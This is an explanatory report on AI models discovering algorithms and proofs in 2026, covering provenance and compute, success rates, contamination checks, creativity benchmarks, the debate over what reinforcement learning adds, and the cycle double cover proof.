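Anthropic's main algorithmic result in November was a quantum algorithm, found by an internal Claude model, that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. Lattice cryptography relies on hard problems about regular arrangements of points in many dimensions, and practical systems often use lattices with extra algebraic structure for efficiency. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the algorithm does not break the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, though the panel expects the attack to improve.

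### Prompts, computation and independence

According to the provenance statement in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal research model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. Hexagon, the archive that hosts the paper, labels the paper's text as primarily AI-generated and records that people understand "some parts" of it.

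Fourteen million tokens is surprisingly few compared with the roughly 900 million that Nvidia's system probably generated for the six problems of the 2026 informatics olympiad. But the models may differ greatly in computation per token, and the 14 million covers only the successful search. The statement doesn't include the prompt or the number of other searches.

Less is known about OpenAI's search. Novaknown, citing *Science*, reports that the first version of the 3-SAT paper was "completely unreadable" and that a team spent ten days rewriting it. That work was on the explanation, so it doesn't show how much people guided the search. The Hirsch preprint appeared in the same batch as the linear programming algorithm. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not disclose the computation it used for the preprint, what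 it asked the model to do, or how much researchers steered the result.

Novaknown reports that OpenAI's model also found its 3-SAT algorithm on 16 October, and Dias and Lima date the first version of OpenAI's preprint to 17 October. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced their results on 26 October. Anthropic describes its work as independent and concurrent, and if the dates are right, its model could not have learned the algorithm from OpenAI's preprint.

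The content of the papers is weaker evidence. Both companies' fastest algorithms compute sums over networks and have the same asymptotic running time, but their crossover points behave differently, and the interpolation method in OpenAI's main text is different from both. The similarities could have arisen without any contact between the companies, since both models could have used the same published techniques. The timing would also be less of a coincidence if both companies routinely tried new models on famous open problems.

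### Failures and the missing success rate

Companies announce the problems that their models solve, so failures are much harder to find. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes several failures in mathematics. GPT-5.5 Pro gave a wrong proof for a problem about algebraic groups and did not solve a problem in combinatorics. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra gave an incomplete answer to another combinatorics problem. GPT-6 Astra could not find a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a problem in algebraic geometry, even with guidance from an expert.

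A failed attempt doesn't show that a model can't solve a problem. Liu and his collaborators build harnesses in which a model proposes arguments, checks them and tries again, and in all four cases a harness succeeded with a model of the same generation. The problem about algebraic groups took 44 minutes, and the combinatorics problem that GPT-5.5 Pro had not solved took about five days. But Liu chose these cases to show what the harnesses add, so they overrepresent problems that a model solves only with a harness.

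OpenAI's October release is one of the few for which the number of attempts is known. According to Liu, an internal model attempted about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, which it grouped into 372 families of results. The number of families is about 9% of the number of problems attempted. Using manuscripts instead gives 18%, but this counts some results more than once, because a family can contain several manuscripts about the same result. About half of the manuscripts were unverified when OpenAI released them, and OpenAI's notes warned that some of the results without a Lean proof could have issues. Within days, three manuscripts were withdrawn because of a sign error and fourteen were revised. OSVerify, a proof-checking system that Liu helped to build, later found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints in one comparison. Such mistakes can be minor or fatal, so the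 comparison doesn't show how many of the results are wrong.

Even a correct count of solved problems would be hard to interpret without knowing how OpenAI chose the 4,000. Most releases don't give the number of attempts. If one company solved 1% of 4,000 problems and another solved 80% of 50, each would have 40 solutions to publish, and readers couldn't tell from the publications alone which model was more reliable. Failed attempts also raise the number of tokens used per solution. If only one search in a hundred succeeded and each search used 14 million tokens, each solution would have taken 1.4 billion tokens on average.

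To measure a success rate, researchers have to fix the list of problems in advance and report every outcome. Liu describes two such attempts from February 2026. In a study of 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia solved four open ones without human help. In First Proof, eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas from their current research, and a majority of the assessors accepted Aletheia's solutions to six of them. An internal OpenAI model solved about five. Aletheia's success rate was therefore below 1% on one list and 60% on the other. Both tests took place about eight months before the 3-SAT algorithms appeared, and neither tested algorithm design.

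## New ideas or recombined old ones

A correct answer to an open research problem is new by definition, but the idea behind it may be old. To judge how original a solution is, one has to decide what counts as a new idea and find out what the model could have copied.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden divided creativity into three kinds, and researchers have since based tests for language models on them. Combinational creativity means making "unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas" (quoted in Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Roll the dice & look before you leap*). Exploratory creativity means finding new results within an existing set of rules, and transformative creativity means changing those rules.

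| Kind | Algorithmic example | Evidence that a model has done it |
|---|---|---|
| Combinational | Solving Two Sum by sorting the list and then moving two markers inwards | The training data and the literature contain the parts but not the combination |
| Exploratory | AlphaTensor's method with 76 multiplications | The result obeys the rules and nobody had published it |
| Transformative | Hashing, which computes a number's address instead of comparing it with others | Familiar methods fail, and the training data do not show the one that works |

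How an algorithm is classified depends on the starting point. Hashing changes the rules for someone who thinks of lookup as a series of comparisons, but it is also a combination of arithmetic and an array. Any Python program is exploratory in a trivial sense, because Python can express every algorithm. The labels are most useful in experiments where the researchers chose the starting point.

### Dates and literature checks

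Contamination is the presence of a test problem or its solution in a model's training data. The simplest way to rule it out is to test the model on problems published after that data was collected. For example, the string problem from the Codeforces contest of 21 November 2026 was too new to be in the training data of the three models that solved it, so they could not have copied its solution. But that data certainly included hashing, so they could still have reused a known technique.

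For older problems, someone has to search the literature. In October 2025, OpenAI claimed that its model had solved ten of Erdős's open problems. Mentat's *The redemption proof* recounts that Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main archive of these problems, pointed out within days that the model had found published solutions. A search like Bloom's can quickly expose an old result, but it can't prove that none exists. It also has to compare methods of the same kind. AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications, for instance, were a first only among methods that work on blocks.

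The origins of a technique are harder to trace than those of a result, especially when the technique is poorly explained. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, a response to another OpenAI proof, criticizes the proof for elaborating on routine steps but introducing the decisive one as if it were obvious. It asks to hear from experts who find the calculations familiar.

In controlled experiments, researchers invent the task, so they know which examples the training included and don't have to infer it. But the problems are small and artificial.

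### New combinations from known links

Nagarajan and colleagues built four such tasks. In Sibling Discovery, a hidden network links parents to their children, and each training example lists two children followed by the parent they share. The model must produce new examples of the same kind. The researchers compare this to the pun "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers", in which "sneakers" connects the seemingly unrelated words "shoes" and "spies". They score a model by the share of its outputs that are valid, absent from the training data, and different from one another.

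The easiest way to make such an example is to choose the parent first and then pick two of its children. Standard next-token training makes this plan hard to learn. The parent comes after both children in the text, so the model only has to look up what they have in common to predict it. The model must therefore learn to predict the second child from the first, without the parent as a guide. With 100 parents of 50 children each, choosing the parent first requires learning 5,000 links between parents and children, while predicting one child from another involves 245,000 ordered pairs of siblings.

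The researchers therefore also trained models to predict all the tokens of an example at once, without seeing the earlier ones. Adding this objective raised the score of Gemma, a Google model with two billion parameters, nearly fivefold on Sibling Discovery and on a related task about triangles. The models trained the standard way failed mainly by repeating their training data. The new objective also helped on two further tasks, which tested exploratory creativity by asking for scrambled lists of links that form a single ring or line when put in order.

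Another change was to put a meaningless random string in front of every training example. Given a new string each time, the trained model produced varied outputs even when it always chose the most probable token. Nagarajan and colleagues say they do not understand why this works.

The experiment shows that standard training can be inefficient at teaching a model to combine facts, but not that it makes new combinations impossible. The researchers expect the gap to shrink with more training data, and they did not test reinforcement learning or long reasoning. A reasoning model could write down the parent before giving the two children, which would remove the obstacle in Sibling Discovery. Writing down a node first would help less with triangles, because no order of the three nodes makes the task easy.

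### A separate test for each kind

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, tested all three of Boden's kinds on mathematics problems. They trained a model on one sort of problem and tested it on another that required a particular kind of step beyond the training:

| Kind | Training problems | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Count the rectangles in an octagon | Count the rectangles in a 12-sided polygon |
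| Compositional | Find the greatest common divisor of two numbers; find the roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials |
| Transformative | Count the words one can make from a few letters | Count words when going through the cases takes too long |

In one transformative problem, the task is to count the words of length n that can be made from n − 1 copies each of a, b and c. The model learns from the training problems to go through the possible numbers of each letter. Here it is much easier to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that need n copies of one letter. For n = 5, this gives 243 − 3 = 240.

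The researchers used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 problems for each test. Results on the exploratory tests were mixed. On logic puzzles, accuracy started at 30% and rose by 61 percentage points at the training difficulty and by 53 points on harder puzzles. On greatest common divisor problems, accuracy at the fifth difficulty level was 3% after training on the four easiest levels.

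Combining skills was harder. Training raised accuracy on one geometry skill by nearly 70 points, from 13%, but accuracy on most types of problem that required two skills rose by only a few points, and on the type about divisors of polynomials it did not rise. On transformative problems, accuracy mostly stayed close to zero. It rose by 10 points on one type, but only because the familiar method still worked on the simpler variants. On another type, about the rank of a matrix, accuracy fell from 70% to about 40%, apparently because practising one method had made the model less likely to use a better one.

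A model can get better at combining steps by practising combinations. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models trained on two-part problems, where the second part depends on the answer to the first, were tested on three-part problems. A model with eight billion parameters scored 73.7%, compared with 46.4% after training on ordinary problems, and one with 30 billion scored 78.4%, compared with 58.5%. However, these problems can be solved one part at a time. OMEGA excluded such chains by design and used problems that require skills to work together.

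### An unfamiliar programming language

DELTA, a second benchmark from Yiyou Sun's group, tests whether reinforcement learning can teach a model an algorithm it had never produced. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) bases part of the benchmark on Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which robots carry strips of coloured tape. The group turned the game into a small programming language and wrote new puzzles for it, so no model could have seen either. A program can remove the first colour on a tape and branch according to what it was, or add a colour at the end. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept the tapes that contain a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

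A Qwen model with four billion parameters wrote 128 programs for each of the 100 test puzzles, and none of the 12,800 solved its puzzle. The average chance of success per program was therefore probably below one in 4,000. Training the model using GRPO with an all-or-nothing reward did not improve it, as one would expect when every answer in a group fails.

The researchers then rewarded programs for the share of tests they passed. Progress stopped after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. At 768 programs per step, that is at most one success every 13 steps, but the all-or-nothing reward could reinforce these rare successes. After the researchers switched back to that reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose suddenly to almost 100%.

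This is good evidence that training can turn a practically absent ability into a reliable one, but weaker evidence of a new idea. A textbook technique detects a pattern by tracking how much of it has matched so far, so the model may have learned to express a known method in an unfamiliar language. The training recipe also failed on a harder family of puzzles, where partial rewards never led to a fully correct program.

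In another part of DELTA, the model wrote programs that simulate bouncing balls. It practised on one complication at a time, such as a moving container or gravity. After training, it solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two complications, up from almost none. Sun, Cao and colleagues suggest that code is easier to combine than mathematics because a program can often merge two existing modules. The model still scored close to zero on the transformative problems, in which special starting conditions make a ball's path repeat perfectly.

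The models that failed these transformative tests are tiny by late-2026 standards, so their failures are weak evidence about the limits of the models that found the 3-SAT algorithms. Those algorithms also don't show how the larger models would do on a controlled test, because nobody outside the companies knows everything the models were trained on.

### When the untrained model catches up

A wider dispute concerns whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (April 2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues tested models on mathematics, programming and problems with images before and after such training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original (base) models caught up and overtook them when each model had tens or hundreds of attempts.

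Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Training then raises its success rate on A to 90% but lowers its success rate on B to zero.

| Attempts per problem | Base model, A | Base model, B | Base model, average | Trained model, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 6% | 45% |
| 10 | 65% | 18% | 42% | 50% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 87% | 93% | 50% |

In one of Yue and colleagues' own training runs, the success rate with a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the success rate within 256 attempts fell.

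Lucky guesses can inflate such results in mathematics, because a wrong argument sometimes produces the right answer. The researchers therefore read the base model's working on 25 of the hardest school-level problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24. They saw the same pattern in programming, where passing all the tests by luck is very unlikely. The base model also assigned high probabilities to the trained model's answers, though they checked this on only two problems. They concluded that the training had added no new reasoning, but that imitating a stronger model could add some.

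The opposing view is that the training was too short. A group at Nvidia argued in ProRL (2025) that longer training on more varied tasks does extend what a model can solve. According to Sun, Cao and colleagues, the group's evidence came from puzzles that the base model did poorly on.

### How firm the crossings are

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, re-examined the curves with stricter statistics, counting a crossing as real only if there was evidence that the trained model was ahead at some number of attempts and behind at a larger one. Of nine published models tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer, only one narrowly met this standard, and it failed after a correction for the number of comparisons.

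The token limit alone could change the conclusion. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out in 30.6% of its answers, compared with 12.2% for the trained version, and unfinished answers count as wrong. The two models' curves did not cross at this limit, but they clearly crossed at 32,000 tokens.

Yang then tested four models on 1,060 competition problems that were not in the training set, with the higher limit and 128 attempts per problem. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters, one of them from ProRL, fell behind their base model somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts. The other two, with seven billion parameters, showed no reliable loss.

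The ProRL model ended 22 problems behind the base model. By Yang's accounting, it never solved 33 problems that the base model had solved at least once, but it solved 11 that the base model had never solved. The curve shows only the net difference, so it hides both gains and losses. ProRL training could also have opposite effects on problems of equal difficulty. The base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After the training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never.

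On the lost problems, the trained models usually completed their reasoning but kept reaching the same wrong answer. Even when Yang gave the ProRL model the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to some of these problems, it reached the right answer in only 17% of attempts. This is a reason not to rely on a single trained model for algorithm design, since more samples will mostly repeat the mistake.

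In a further test, Yang trained one small base model in several ways and allowed 4,096 attempts on the hardest of 3,000 new problems. All four versions trained with GRPO fell behind the base model after about 200 attempts and finished 10 to 17 problems behind. A version trained to imitate written solutions stayed ahead of the base model throughout and finished 24 problems ahead, consistent with Yue and colleagues' findings on imitation. However, the GRPO training lasted only 100 steps, fewer than the DELTA model needed before its sudden improvement.

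Smaller comparisons should be interpreted with caution. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning "sharpens" and "does not expand", because a Qwen model's success rate within 64 attempts fell from 0.667 to 0.633 after training. Those figures match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the difference may be a single problem.

### Rare abilities and new ones

Even a clear crossing of the curves cannot establish that training added no ideas, because the curves count solved problems, and two solutions to the same problem can use different algorithms. More attempts cannot settle whether an ability was absent or only rare, because even random typing would solve every problem given unlimited attempts. Nobody would say that Levin's universal search knows every algorithm just because it would eventually try each one.

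Training a model to perform familiar steps more reliably can also produce solutions that the base model would almost never write. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, it succeeds once in ten billion attempts. If training raises each step to 90%, it succeeds in 35% of attempts. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) reports a similar result in a puzzle where a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, the model solved larger puzzles than it had practised on, using arrangements of operations it had not seen in training.

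Tools may widen the range further, because a model can use the result of one action to choose the next. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave models 64 attempts at each of 300 problems. Training with a search tool raised the number solved from 243 to 251, with 13 problems gained and five lost. The model gained nothing overall in pure mathematics, for which it had no tool. On questions where the first search reveals what to search for next, reinforcement learning added four problems overall, while imitating expert examples lost four. This was the clearest contrast, though all of these differences are small.

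*KARL* (2026) reports that a search agent did better with two attempts after training than its base model did with sixteen. But sixteen attempts are too few to show that training created a new ability, because it could have made a rare existing ability reliable.

Outside help can more directly extend the range of problems a model can solve. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a teacher guided models on problems at or beyond the limit of their ability, and reinforcement learning then strengthened what they had learned. The models solved more problems within 256 attempts, but the new ideas came partly from the teacher.

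### The cycle double cover proof

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for about 50 years. The result is a theorem about networks rather than an algorithm, but it led to an unusually specific account of where a model's ideas may have come from.

The conjecture states that every network without a bridge, an edge whose removal would disconnect part of the network, has a collection of closed loops that covers each edge exactly twice. For example, in a network of four nodes with an edge between every two, the four triangles form such a collection because each edge belongs to two of them. Carmesin confirms in *The cycle double cover theorem* that the proof is correct.

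The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* quotes Bloom, who called the result "a very nice proof" that was short, elementary, and within reach of mathematicians in the 1980s. He traced its main ideas at least as far back as a 1983 paper by Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger. OpenAI's *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* does not mention that paper, so a reader could think that the model invented the strategy. Bloom's complaint concerns only the source of the method, since OpenAI's paper does credit the people who posed the conjecture, a survey by Jaeger, and several partial results.

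Bloom assumed that the earlier work had strongly influenced the proof, because such models generally start by finding and reading every related paper. The prompt barred the model from searching online for whether anyone had solved the conjecture, but it could also have learned the older ideas in training. Either way, readers could not tell from the paper which ideas were borrowed and which were new.

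The new part seems to have been a small, counterintuitive change. Bloom imagined a mathematician trying the natural way to label the network, finding that the algebra didn't work, and giving up, whereas the AI kept trying small variations. In Boden's terms, this is exploration near a known method.

People built that persistence into the setup. The prompt instructed the model to assume that a complete proof existed, which gave it some of the assurance contestants have that a problem can be solved. The prompt also ruled out partial results and required at least eight hours of work before giving up, although the proof took less than one hour. Most of the 64 parallel agents worked without information about which approach looked most promising, so they were less likely to converge on it too early. Other agents checked each proof against a list of common errors.

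Bloom compared the result with an OpenAI model's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". The model used known tools, though their use on this problem appeared to be new. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thought people had probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true.

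### Human discoveries also recombine

One reply to Bloom is that mathematicians also combine existing techniques. Sun, Hu and colleagues themselves cite Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture as an example. Very few human algorithms would count as new if recombining old ideas disqualified them. Combination is also one of Boden's three kinds of creativity, so a proof that recombines old ideas can still be creative.

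The reply does not resolve the complaint about credit, because mathematicians who build on a 1983 paper are expected to cite it. It also does not establish how much work a recombination took. Connecting two methods for the first time is a larger step than adjusting a method already designed for the problem, and readers need the references to tell which of these a model has done.

Bloom expects AI to settle more conjectures that need only existing theory, "plus a lot of patience and belief", but he thinks such conjectures are probably a small proportion of open problems.

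Models are less persistent in ordinary research. In Hong's November 2026 tests at Epoch AI, even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts. The cycle double cover prompt countered both habits by keeping the agents' approaches separate and requiring a complete proof. Research projects rarely have such a clear test of when the work is finished, so it is harder to specify in a prompt when a model should keep looking for a better idea.
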